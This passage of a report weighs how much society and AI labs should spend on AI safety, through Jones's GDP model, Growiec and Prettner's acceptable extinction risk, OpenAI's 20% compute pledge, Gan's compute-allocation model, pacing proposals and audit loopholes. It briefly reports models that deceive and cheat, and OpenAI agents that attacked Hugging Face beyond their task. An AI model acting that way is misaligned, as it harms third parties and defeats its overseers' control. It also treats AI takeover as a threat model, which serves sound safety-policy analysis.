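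| Share of GDP spent each year | Cost of spending slightly more | Benefit of spending slightly more |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| 5% | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 15.8% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 1.1 |

In Jones's calculation, society should spend 15.8% of GDP, which would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. Halving the initial risk reduces the recommended share to 8.3%, and doubling the risk raises it to 23.2%. Including one future generation as large as the present one, with lives worth twice as much because they are only beginning, raises the share to 29.5%.

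Jones's answer falls if spending is either less or more effective than he assumes. If spending a year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk, his answer falls to 7.2%. It falls to 12.5% if that spending removes 80%, because society then gets most of the protection it wants for less money.

### The simulations

Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones solved the model 10 million times, each time drawing the inputs at random from ranges in which every value was equally likely.

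| | Main simulation | With one future generation | With initial risk up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of GDP | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Cases with at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |
| Cases with no spending | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |

His best-known conclusion, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is usually justified, comes from the middle row. For the United States, that is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026).

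Optimal spending is zero when the risk is so small, or money does so little to reduce it, that even the first dollar would bring less than a dollar of benefit. In Jones's main case, this happens if the initial risk is below about 0.24%. In more than 98% of the simulated cases, optimal spending is either zero or at least 1% of GDP.

The 65% is the share of cases in which society should spend at least 1% when Jones gives every value in his ranges an equal chance. It isn't the probability that society ought to spend that much. The ranges are guesses, and raising the top of one from 2% to 10% increased the share to 86.5%.

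### A problem with the units

The worked case doesn't fit the simple argument it started from. Spending 15.8% of income every year for ten years costs about 1.6 years of consumption, or $88,000 per person, and lowers the risk of extinction by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 to each person, less than half of what it costs them.

The mismatch seems to come from the length of the period. In the March 2025 version of the paper, x is a share of ten years' income, but the value of life is entered as 180 times one year's consumption. As a multiple of ten years' consumption, it should be 18. Jones's slides from August 2025 have the same numbers.

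Correcting this divides the benefits in the worked case by ten. The first dollar spent then brings $0.42 of benefit, so the best amount to spend is nothing. By a rough calculation, only about 15% of the cases in the main simulation would justify any spending, or about half if the initial risk could be as high as 10%.

The argument can still support large spending after this correction, but with a ten-year period, the risk must be ten times as high to justify the same amount. Spending 8.3% of GDP makes sense if the initial risk is 5%, and 15.8% makes sense if it is 10%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median risk estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. He chose 1% to be cautious, and at that level his main case no longer supports spending.

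The shorter calculation still holds, but its 1.8% becomes 0.18% of GDP a year for ten years, or about $56 billion a year in the United States. That is still 30 times the $1.85 billion in safety grants that Manifund expects in 2026.

### How much risk a dollar removes

The other doubtful input is how much spending reduces risk. Jones assumes that it takes a whole year's GDP, about $31 trillion, to remove half of the removable risk. This is a very pessimistic guess about the first few billion dollars, implying that $1.85 billion would lower the risk of extinction by about one chance in five million. Many people in the field would expect the best available projects to do much more, but they have no measurements to prove it.

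Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, needs a similar number for a model of how fast AI companies should advance. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger. Gan therefore infers the number from the opinions of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that thinks strict outside limits on each company's risk would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. If those limits work like a one-year pause for safety research, a month of research at a lab's usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger, and eight months remove half.

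Anthropic's safety compute cost about $60 million a month in the first half of 2026, on the earlier estimate from its accounts. At that rate, three labs would spend about $1.4 billion over eight months, which is a very rough estimate of the cost of Gan's scenario. The true figure could be many times higher, because the scenario concerns future labs with much more compute and leaves out pay. Still, Jones's $31 trillion is about 22,000 times the $1.4 billion estimate, and both figures come from judgement.

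The next table shows how much the result depends on the cost of halving the removable risk. It corrects the units and varies only that cost, keeping Jones's assumption of a 1% risk, half of it removable.

| Cost of halving the removable risk | Best share of US GDP each year | Best yearly spending |
|---|---|---|
| $31 trillion | 0% | nothing |
| $5 trillion | 2.1% | $660 billion |
| $1 trillion | 1.2% | $370 billion |
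| $100 billion | 0.23% | $70 billion |
| $10 billion | 0.03% | $10 billion |
| $1.4 billion | 0.006% | $1.8 billion |

If safety research is nearly useless, society should spend nothing on it. If it works as well as in Gan's scenario, society should spend about what funders already expect to give in 2026. At any effectiveness between those extremes, society is spending too little, often by a factor of a hundred or more. Jones's figure of 1% of GDP is therefore still reasonable for someone who thinks a trillion dollars, well spent over a decade, could halve the removable part of the risk.

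The lower rows of the table are probably less precise than they look, because they rest on the assumption that each further halving costs as much as the last. Researchers may solve the easiest problems first, in which case later spending would achieve much less than early spending.

### How much risk would be worth accepting

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner start from a different choice, whether to accept powerful AI at all. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine AI taking over the world's main decisions. If its goals match human interests, the economy grows by 30% a year, compared with 1.75% without a takeover. If they don't, everyone dies at once. The largest acceptable probability of the bad outcome is:

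p = 1 − W₀ ÷ W₁

W₀ is total human welfare without a takeover, and W₁ is total welfare with a takeover that goes well. Both add up utility over all future years, counting each year 3% less than the one before. If fast growth doubled welfare, society should accept up to a 50% chance of extinction, but if it raised welfare by only 1%, the highest acceptable chance would be about 1%.

The result depends heavily on θ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion. The higher θ is, the less extra consumption adds to the welfare of people who are already rich.

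| θ | Largest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ of 1.5, based on studies of individual behaviour, which gives their headline limit of 0.28%. Jones found a similar pattern in an earlier thought experiment about AI that raises growth to 10% a year. The limit was 33% with θ at 1, but 2% or less with θ at 2 or 3. It rose again, to about 25%, if AI also halved death rates, because people would then be trading one risk of death for another.

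The 0.28% also depends on the choice of units. When θ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so it matters how close people already are to it. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to live. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum, presumably because they count in dollars a year and set the minimum at one dollar. People today would then already have 99.5% of the highest utility possible, so even unlimited wealth could add almost nothing.

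If the minimum is $1,000 a year instead, and everything else stays the same, the limit rises from 0.28% to about 9%. That is still below many experts' estimates of the risk. A 5% risk would be acceptable under this higher limit but is about 18 times the original one.

Growiec and Prettner then estimate what people would pay to make the takeover safe, setting θ at 1 to be cautious. To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever. Growiec and Prettner compare this with the roughly $50 million that donors spent on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020 and call the underinvestment "colossal".

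The price is so high partly because the people paying it live in an economy that grows by 30% a year, so they would soon be much richer than anyone today even after paying. More importantly, the calculation assumes that the payment removes the risk completely. It shows that safety would be worth a great deal if money could buy it, but it doesn't estimate how much risk a given amount of spending would remove, which Jones at least tries to do.

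Growiec and Prettner also exaggerate how widely their conclusion applies in one of their comparisons. They write that people would pay at least 10% of consumption even on the very low risk estimate of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher. LeCun puts the risk below 0.01%, and they reproduce his figure by assuming that a takeover is very unlikely. But their calculation of what people would pay assumes that a takeover has already happened, when the risk on the same assumptions is about 2%, some 200 times LeCun's estimate.

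### Low estimates of the risk

People who think the danger is tiny have good reason to reject these sums. In addition to LeCun's view, Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate of 0.38% from superforecasters, a group of forecasters with strong records. Gan reports a much higher estimate from the forecasting group Samotsvety, which gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. These estimates cover different events and periods, so they are only roughly comparable.

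Even a low estimate of the risk can imply high spending. If a trillion dollars would halve the removable risk, the corrected model still gives spending of about $230 billion a year at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, though it gives zero at 0.01%. A sceptic of high spending therefore has to believe either that the risk is far below 1% or that money can't do much to reduce it.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that such work assumes a misaligned superintelligence will harm humans. An AI with goals of its own might have reasons to leave people alone or trade with them, in which case a high probability of misalignment wouldn't mean an equally high probability of extinction. This is a fair criticism of Growiec and Prettner, whose formula treats the two probabilities as equal. It matters less for Jones, who starts directly from the probability of extinction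 and also counts the danger that people will misuse AI, for example to design a virus.

### Whether anyone could spend the money

The safety grants expected in 2026 are about 0.6% of Jones's figure of 1% of American GDP. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a New York Times article, used McAleese's total for 2024 and got 0.03%. The field couldn't absorb the rest of the money in a year or two, because it is already short of grantmakers and of projects ready to start.

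In the model, a dollar is as effective in the first year as in the tenth, no matter how much is spent at once. A reader who replied to *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), an online post about the paper, was more pessimistic. Because many people who work on reducing AI risk already accuse others in the field of increasing it, the reader feared that $100 billion a year could do more harm than no money at all, though much would depend on who made the decisions. That is quite possible, since so much safety money could easily end up paying for work that mainly makes AI more useful.

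But not all of the spending has to go through grantmakers. The 4% of GDP that Americans gave up during the pandemic was mostly lost output rather than money that someone had to hand out. Jones lists slowing AI down, or concentrating on narrow uses such as medical research, as possible ways to lower the risk. If a slower pace cost the economy 1% of GDP, that would count as spending in his sense, and no institution would need to hire anyone to spend it. His figure is therefore better read as the amount that might be worth giving up for safety than as a research budget.

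Jones suggests that a smaller sum, about a third of 1% of GDP or $100 billion a year, would be easy to justify. He also raises the idea of taxing GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, to pay for safety research. Raising $100 billion would require a tax of about 13.5% on the $740 billion that four American companies planned to invest in data centres in 2026, or a higher rate if the tax applied only to the chips.

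### Society and the single donor

The argument for a tax is that no lab has a reason to spend the amount that would be best for society. A lab that slows down bears the loss itself, while the benefit goes to everyone. Gilson quotes Jones calling this a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab decides that the race will happen anyway and it might as well take part. A government can change the incentives for all the labs in its country at once, but not for labs in other countries.

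American society will pay $10 million to save one of its own members, but a donor can often save a life for much less. Another reader of the same post pointed out that charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life for about $5,000. Spending that passes a government's cost-benefit test could therefore still be a poor use of a donor's money.

The better option for the donor again depends on how well the spending works. On Jones's main assumptions, the first dollars spent on AI safety would save a life for about $1.1 million, counting all of the roughly 8 billion people alive. GiveWell's charities would save more than 200 times as many lives per dollar. The two would be equal if halving the removable risk cost about $140 billion. If it cost less, a donor who puts the risk at 1% and cares only about people alive today would save more lives through AI safety.

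## Pledges and proposals to reserve a share of compute for safety

A tax on chips would make labs pay for safety through the government. More directly, each lab could reserve a fixed share of its compute for safety research, so that safety research gets more compute as the lab grows. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in 2023, but its wording did not commit the company to increase safety compute as it grew.

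### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set out a four-year plan to learn how to control AI systems much smarter than people. A new team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, would build an automated alignment researcher roughly as good as a human one and run it on vast amounts of compute. OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years."

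The words "to date" limit the pledge to a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company later doubled its compute, the pledge would cover only 10% of the new total. The South China Morning Post reported the pledge without this limit, as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

The phrase "over the next four years" is also unclear. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a person familiar with the team's work who said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the total in the last. The table shows how much compute safety would get under each reading if OpenAI had 100 units in the first year and doubled its compute every year.

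| Year | All compute | A fifth of everything | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 1 unit for three years, then 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 200 | 20% | 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 20% | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 800 | 20% | 2.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| All four years | 1,500 | 20% | 5.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Only the first reading keeps safety's share constant, and the wording doesn't support that reading. Assuming that compute doubles every year is also cautious, since OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is roughly three times its 2025 budget.

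OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. It got a much smaller amount in the company's quarterly budgets. When it asked for extra chips between budgets, managers routinely refused. The team published one set of experiments, on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

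Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever then stopped working with the team, so it lost its only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. But another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

The sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or shares. But Leike wrote publicly after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions. So it is fairly clear that the team got much less than it expected. It is less clear that OpenAI broke its promise. Nobody has published how much compute the team received, and under the last interpretation in the table, a lab could deliver almost nothing for three years and still be on schedule. OpenAI had also said that it expected many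 teams to contribute, so it could have counted alignment work elsewhere in the company toward the pledge.

### A third of the budget or a quarter of the chips

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in Science in 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. This target grows with the budget, so it avoids the main weakness of OpenAI's pledge. But "ethical use" could include work on fairness or privacy that has little to do with catastrophic risk, so a lab could meet the target while spending less than a third on preventing catastrophes.

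The AI Futures Project wants a minimum share of all compute, including the chips that serve customers, to be reserved for safety. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group's wider plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, lost trust in OpenAI's leaders and left the company shortly before its superalignment team collapsed.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that American law require frontier labs to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish. This would leave at most 5% for capabilities research. Labs could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to safety non-profits. The safety minimum would start at about 5%, which is low enough to do little harm if labs wasted it or used it for capabilities, and would rise once regulators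 had worked out the rules. The group wrote the proposals in about a week and calls them tentative.

The percentages are misleading on their own because they are shares of different totals. The next table applies each one to Anthropic's compute costs in the first half of 2026, which were $8.95 billion in total and at least $5.93 billion for research and internal use. The figure for OpenAI's pledge is calculated as if Anthropic had made the same promise in mid-2025, based on its compute costs in the first half of that year, and kept delivering the full 20%.

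| Rule | Share | Share of what | Safety compute in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own measurement | 6% | Research compute | $0.36 billion |
| AI Futures Project, at first | 5% | All compute | $0.45 billion |
| OpenAI's pledge, made a year earlier | 20% | All compute a year earlier | $0.47 billion |
| Bengio and colleagues | 33% | Research compute | $1.98 billion |
| AI Futures Project, later | 25% | All compute | $2.24 billion |

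The 5% minimum and the 20% pledge come to almost the same amount because Anthropic's compute costs nearly quadrupled in a year. Neither is far above what Anthropic seems to spend already. The one-third proposal would increase its safety compute more than fivefold. It would also add spending on staff pay, because it applies to the whole research budget.

The AI Futures Project's full proposal would change capabilities research far more than safety research. At Anthropic, safety compute would rise about sixfold, while the rest of the company's research compute would fall by more than 90%. Most of that fall would result from the requirement that at least 70% of compute go to paying customers. They accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute costs in early 2026, so the requirement would more than double the compute they get.

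### Gan's model of a lab

Any increase in the safety share has to come from somewhere. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares the two possible sources, customers and capability research. The model covers an 18-month period that begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost everything. A regulator decides how one lab divides its compute, which doubles every six months:

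x + s + i = 1

Here x is the share of compute for capability research, s the share for safety research and i the share for customers. Gan assumes starting values of 50%, 5% and 45%, which are in the range of the labs' published figures.

Capability research, which makes AI stronger, speeds up with the square root of the compute it gets, so a lab that halves the share of compute it gives to this research keeps about 71% of the research speed. The research also speeds up tenfold over the period, because better models do research faster. With total compute still growing, halving the share would delay the end of the period by only 4.1 months.

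**Safety research builds knowledge.** The amount gained in a month is:

0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 0.05))

The first half of the expression in brackets represents learning that needs no special compute, such as what a lab finds out by watching its own products. The second half depends on the safety share. At a 5% share, the expression equals 1. Tripling the share to about 15% raises it to 1.36, so learning increases by only 36%.

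**Knowledge lowers all later danger.** If S is the knowledge built up so far, the danger in any month is:

(risk from having such a capable model + risk from making it more capable) × e^(−S)

When S reaches 0.69, the danger is half what it would be with no knowledge. Slower progress adds to the first kind of risk, because a dangerous model is in use for more months, but it doesn't add to the second.

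Gan calculates the chance that people permanently lose control of AI by adding up the danger over the whole period. If the total is H, the chance is 1 − e^(−H). Gan sets H at 1.39 for the starting shares, which gives a 75% chance.

**The regulator must limit both customers' losses and delays to capabilities.** Customers' benefit rises with the square root of their compute, and in the main case they may lose no more than 11.5% of that benefit over the period. The regulator can therefore cut their share of compute from 45% to 35.2% and raise safety's share from 5% to 14.8%. No advance in capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival could otherwise overtake the lab.

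Gan then compares different ways to use the same allowance. The second column of results repeats the calculation for a 25% risk.

| Rule | Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe | Same, if it starts at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting shares | 5% throughout | 75% | 25% |
| Constant increase | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% | 16.3% |
| Most of the increase early | More than a third at first, then falling to 5% | 51.0% | 13.8% |

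Under both new rules, all the extra compute comes from customers, so capabilities advance as fast as before. Early safety work helps more because knowledge gained in the first months reduces the danger in all the later ones. Customers also give up less early on, since the lab has fewer chips and weaker models then. Safety's share reaches its 5% minimum when AI is halfway to the final level of capability.

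### Who should give up the compute

The regulator could instead take the compute from capability research. According to Gan, this is the cheaper source when:

danger removed ÷ customer benefit lost, if research pays > danger removed ÷ customer benefit lost, if customers pay

Taking compute from capability research removes more danger per chip, because slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability. Customers keep their compute during the period but wait longer for better models. They may also wait longer for more compute, because capability research is no longer using its half of the chips once the period ends, and those chips could go to customers.

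How much is lost through that second delay depends on whether the freed chips can serve customers. The table shows both cases when safety already gets 14.8% of compute. Danger is measured in H and customer benefit in the model's own units, both per unit of compute share moved.

| | Customers pay | Research pays, and its chips can later serve customers | Research pays, and they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
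| Danger removed | 3.29 | 4.10 | 4.10 |
| Customer benefit lost | 39.3 | 66.1 | 37.1 |
| Danger removed per unit of benefit lost | 0.084 | 0.062 | 0.111 |

If customers can use all the freed chips, their share of compute jumps to 95% at the end of the period. They then lose a lot from a delay, so taking compute from them now does less harm. If they can never use more than their original 45%, they lose little from a delay, and the compute should come from research instead. The better source changes when customers can use about 63.5% of all compute.

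Whether the compute for safety should come from research or from serving customers also depends on how much research starts with. When research has most of the chips, losing a few hardly slows it. If research starts with more than 64% of the compute, the safety share should come from research, regardless of how many of the freed chips customers could use later. If research starts with less than 42%, the safety share should come from the compute that serves customers, even if they couldn't use any of the freed chips.

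Real labs are close enough to these limits for the answer to change from year to year. Gan cites estimates that research and development made up about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. At Anthropic, the share of compute spending that didn't serve paying customers rose from at least 62% in 2025 to at least 73% in the first half of 2026. Gan concludes that Anthropic should pay for more safety by slowing its capability research.

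That conclusion is less certain than the 73% suggests, because the figure includes free users and safety research. Removing free users, using Tom's Hardware's upper estimate, would lower it to 66%, and also removing safety research would lower it to about 62%, just under the limit. Gan acknowledges that the true research share could be below 64%, but also points out that Anthropic's customers already get less compute than they need while the company keeps its research chips for research.

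The choice also depends on how quickly the value of extra compute to customers diminishes. If value grows with the square root of compute, four times the compute is worth twice as much. If it were worth only about 1.4 times as much, the reserved compute should come from research in both of the table's cases, and if it were worth nearly three times as much, it should come from customers in both. Short-run studies of how demand for AI models responds to prices provide some evidence for taking it from research, because they imply that extra use loses value very quickly, but longer-run responses could differ.

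The case for slowing research gets stronger as customers are asked to give up more. When the regulator may take 34.5% of customers' benefit, taking compute only from customers lowers the risk from 75% to 36%. Taking it from research as well lowers the risk to 34% if customers can use the freed chips and to 28% if they can't. At the original allowance of 11.5%, the choice of source changes the risk by less than one percentage point, as long as the lab does most of the extra safety work early. So for a modest increase in safety compute, the timing matters more than whether the compute comes from customers or research.

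The model doesn't include prices, so it doesn't show what a lab would lose. Moving ten percentage points of Anthropic's compute from paying customers to safety would have shifted about $0.9 billion of compute in the first half of 2026. At the average return on serving those customers, Anthropic would have given up about $6.1 billion, more than a third of its revenue, which gives a lab a reason not to do this alone.

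### How much the results depend on the inputs

Like Gan's other model, this one starts from the AI Futures Project's opinion that strict risk limits could lower the 75% to about 40%. Gan chose the 0.086 to match that opinion, so the fall from 75% to 51% doesn't measure what safety research achieves, and the model isn't independent evidence that the group's proposals would work.

The next table varies the productivity of safety research to show how much depends on that choice. It keeps the underlying dangers fixed and compares the starting shares with a constant safety share of 14.5%.

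| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe, 5% for safety | Chance of catastrophe, 14.5% for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the assumed level | 98% | 97% |
| Half | 94% | 88% |
| As assumed | 75% | 58% |
| One and a half times | 51% | 31% |

If safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed, nearly tripling the safety share barely reduces the risk. The rows also start from different levels of risk, because even the original 5% reduces risk less when safety research is less productive.

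Another important assumption is that the danger ends after the 18-month period, perhaps because a very capable AI that is still under control can help keep its successors safe. If the danger continued afterwards at the same underlying level, declining only as safety knowledge grew, a catastrophe would be almost certain under either rule. The model also covers only one lab, whose rival never reacts.

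The advice to do most of the safety work early also depends on a month of safety research being equally useful whether models are weak or strong. The AI Futures Project instead thinks time is most valuable late in the period, when smarter AI can help with alignment, and criticises its own fixed shares because they mostly slow the earlier stages. In Gan's model, giving safety more compute relative to customers later on could make sense only if the productivity of safety research more than tripled over the period. That doesn't seem far-fetched, given that capability research becomes ten times as fast in the same model.

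### Slowing capabilities to give safety time

A lab can also narrow the gap without spending more on safety. If Gan's lab cut capability research from 50% to 25% of its compute and used the freed compute to serve customers, the ratio of capability to safety compute would fall from 10:1 to 5:1. Under the AI Futures Project's figures of 5% for capabilities and 25% for safety, safety would get five times as much compute as capabilities.

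Lowering the ratio by slowing capability research helps only if people use the extra time well. Halving capability research would gain 4.1 months, in which the original amount of safety work would lower the final danger by about 30%. But dangerous models would also be in use for longer. Gan finds that slowing capability research would increase the total danger if safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as assumed.

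In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. When people called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought models were too weak for research on them to reveal much about the dangers of later ones, and compared such research to investigating human psychology with experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these problems directly.

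Amodei asked for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants labs to use the time to run their operations more carefully, improve alignment and interpretability, and test models for longer.

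Amodei doesn't propose a fixed share for safety. In Gan's terms, capability research would give up resources, but labs would decide how much of them went to safety. A lab could therefore slow its capability research and use the spare chips to serve more customers. That would still reduce the ratio and give existing safety teams more time, but not more resources.

While training of its next flagship model is on hold until January, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, monitoring, compliance and similar teams, and is moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at the company in March, so this is a large change, though some of the new jobs are in security or compliance. Smaller capability experiments continue, which will make up for part of the delay. Anthropic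 doesn't seem to have said how many chips it moved to safety.

Amodei also wants a law that would make labs wait before using a new frontier model to help build a stronger one. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* gives the wait as 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project suggests a wait of around nine months, as an alternative to its minimum shares. Either rule would slow capabilities research that relies on AI, whatever share of the chips that research used.

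The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes that regulators first decide which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what point. If a lab passed that point, regulators would give it incentives to move compute and staff from that research to serving customers, building new applications or making further automation safer. This avoids slowing research before there is a clear danger, but it depends on someone noticing the danger in time, and there is less time to notice once AI has sped up the research.

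Some critics think a modest slowdown is too little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that careful work and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If alignment is much harder than Amodei assumes, an extra year may not be enough, however many chips the safety teams get. Part of Amodei's reply is that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped, so even the project's stricter plan could gain only about a year unless China slowed down too.

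### Checking the share

OpenAI's pledge had no outside auditor. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for independent auditors and oversight by a committee of each company's board. But, as Gan notes, it doesn't require the companies to reserve any compute for safety research.

Amodei wants every frontier lab to give outside evaluators employee-like access, much as some banks have regulators working inside them. Anthropic has begun to do this. Such evaluators could check job logs and talk to the people who run experiments, so it would have been much harder to leave the superalignment team short of chips without outsiders knowing. The AI Futures Project proposes similar auditors, along with whistleblower protection and, if necessary, equipment that monitors traffic between chips.

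Auditors can tell whether a chip is serving customers more easily than they can tell what a research project is for. Many projects help both safety and capabilities, so a lab under pressure to meet a target could relabel some of them as safety. Anthropic could raise safety's share of its research compute from 6% to one-third by relabeling 27 percentage points of the rest, without changing the research itself. Its ratio of other research compute to safety compute would fall from about 16:1 to 2:1.

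Relabelling would also reduce the benefit in Gan's model. If half of the 14.8% for safety were really capability research, the extra learning compared with a 5% share would fall from 36% to 11%, and capabilities would advance about 7% faster. Gan does test a case in which all of the safety work is genuine but also speeds up capabilities a fifth as much as ordinary capability research would. The risk then rises only from 58.1% to 58.7%. Relabelling is therefore a bigger problem in the model than moderate side effects.

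To discourage labs from using their safety compute for capabilities work, the AI Futures Project proposes requiring them to publish the results and most of the code from that compute. A lab that used it to develop a better training method would pay the whole cost and share the method with its competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat. Auditors would mainly check that the lab had published everything, which is easier than judging whether each project counted as safety.

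Some of the best safety experiments use a lab's newest models and training code, which the lab won't want to reveal. If publication rules are too strict, researchers may choose older models and less relevant questions. The AI Futures Project would let labs withhold certain code, such as code that reveals a model's design, and researchers ask auditors for other exceptions. But each exception makes it easier again to hide capabilities research. Some safety results are also dangerous to publish, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards.

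Publication seems most useful when the minimum is small, because audits may be too imprecise to check it. If the 6% error that Dean and Larsen expect from an audit is a share of all compute, an auditor might be unable to prove that a lab had missed the AI Futures Project's initial 5% minimum, even if the lab had used no compute for safety. A 25% minimum would be easier to check.

A lab could also move work outside the accounts by selling compute to another company, counting this as serving customers, and buying back training data that the other company had made with it. The AI Futures Project would ban labs from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' conversations. A lab might instead give safety teams its oldest chips, or chips at times when no one else wanted them. A rule that counted only chip-hours would treat these as equal to the newest chips, so the share would need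 to be measured in computing power that the teams could use.

The AI Futures Project would ultimately prefer a limit on each lab's estimated risk, such as 1% a month, because a compute share measures effort instead of safety. Under a risk limit, a lab would gain nothing by buying compute that its safety researchers couldn't use well. But the limit would depend on assessors' judgement, and labs would press them for low estimates. It would also be hard to prove that an assessor was biased, whereas a lab that secretly diverted its safety chips would be breaking a much clearer rule.

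## What the cases agree on, and where the next dollar or hour does most

People who want labs to reserve compute for safety, or donors to give more, usually begin with how far safety lags behind capabilities. Published ratios of capabilities to safety range from under 10 to 1 to more than 500 to 1, and the table compares the main ones. The row on frontier researchers comes from 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, which estimates that around 1,000 people research alignment and control and that probably under 10,000 researchers work on frontier AI.

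| What the ratio compares | Year | Scope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money: private AI investment and safety grants | 2025 | US companies; thirteen funders | 505 to 1 |
| Money: data-centre investment and safety grants | 2026, forecast | Four US companies; thirteen funders | 400 to 1 |
| Money: research compute without final training runs, and safety grants | 2026, forecast | OpenAI; thirteen funders | 12 to 1 |
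| Compute: other research and safety research | One week in July 2026 | Anthropic | 16 to 1 |
| People: everyone in machine learning and technical safety researchers | 2023 | World, partly a guess | about 300 to 1 |
| People: other employees and safety staff | March 2026 | Four frontier labs | at least 28 to 1 |
| People: frontier AI researchers and people in alignment and control | about 2025 | World | under 10 to 1 |
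| Papers: other AI articles and safety articles, broadly defined | 2019–2024 | Articles in English | 32 to 1 |
| Papers: other papers and safety papers, narrowly defined | 2026 | Leading conferences | 11 to 1 |

In all nine cases, capabilities receive far more resources than risk reduction. The three ratios of 300 to 1 or more compare a narrow count of safety work with something much broader than frontier research, such as start-ups in every branch of AI. The other six ratios are roughly between 10 to 1 and 30 to 1.

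The OpenAI row counts only exploratory research as capabilities spending, about $22.5 billion according to Epoch AI's figures. The data-centre row uses the same safety grants, so the 33-fold difference between the two rows comes entirely from how capabilities spending is defined.

The ratio for frontier researchers compares a narrow group with a broad one. The figure of 1,000 comes from McAleese's count, and nearly half the people in it do policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. Comparing 10,000 researchers with only the 600 or so technical staff gives at most 17 to 1.

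Paper counts can overstate or understate safety's share of AI research. They leave out the capabilities work that labs keep private, which makes safety's share look larger. But as a reader of *how much of ai labs research is safety* pointed out, they also include Google DeepMind's many natural science papers, which make safety's share there look smaller than it is in the lab's work on language models.

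Some of the differences are real. The ratio of money would probably exceed the ratio of people even if everyone agreed on definitions, because of the compute that capabilities researchers use. Changes over time are also real when the method stays the same. One language model classified the papers from every year at the leading conferences, and the ratio fell from about 65 to 1 in 2023 to 11 to 1 in 2026.

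The money ratios have changed less. OpenAI's compute budget and the safety grants both roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026, so the ratio in the OpenAI row is still close to its 2025 level of about 13 to 1. Data-centre investment only doubled, so its ratio to safety grants fell by about 40%, if funders give as much as Manifund expects.

### The argument from neglectedness

80,000 Hours ranks problems by multiplying their scale, solvability and neglectedness. Neglectedness matters because the first people to work on a problem can choose the most useful tasks, which leaves less useful ones for people who join later.

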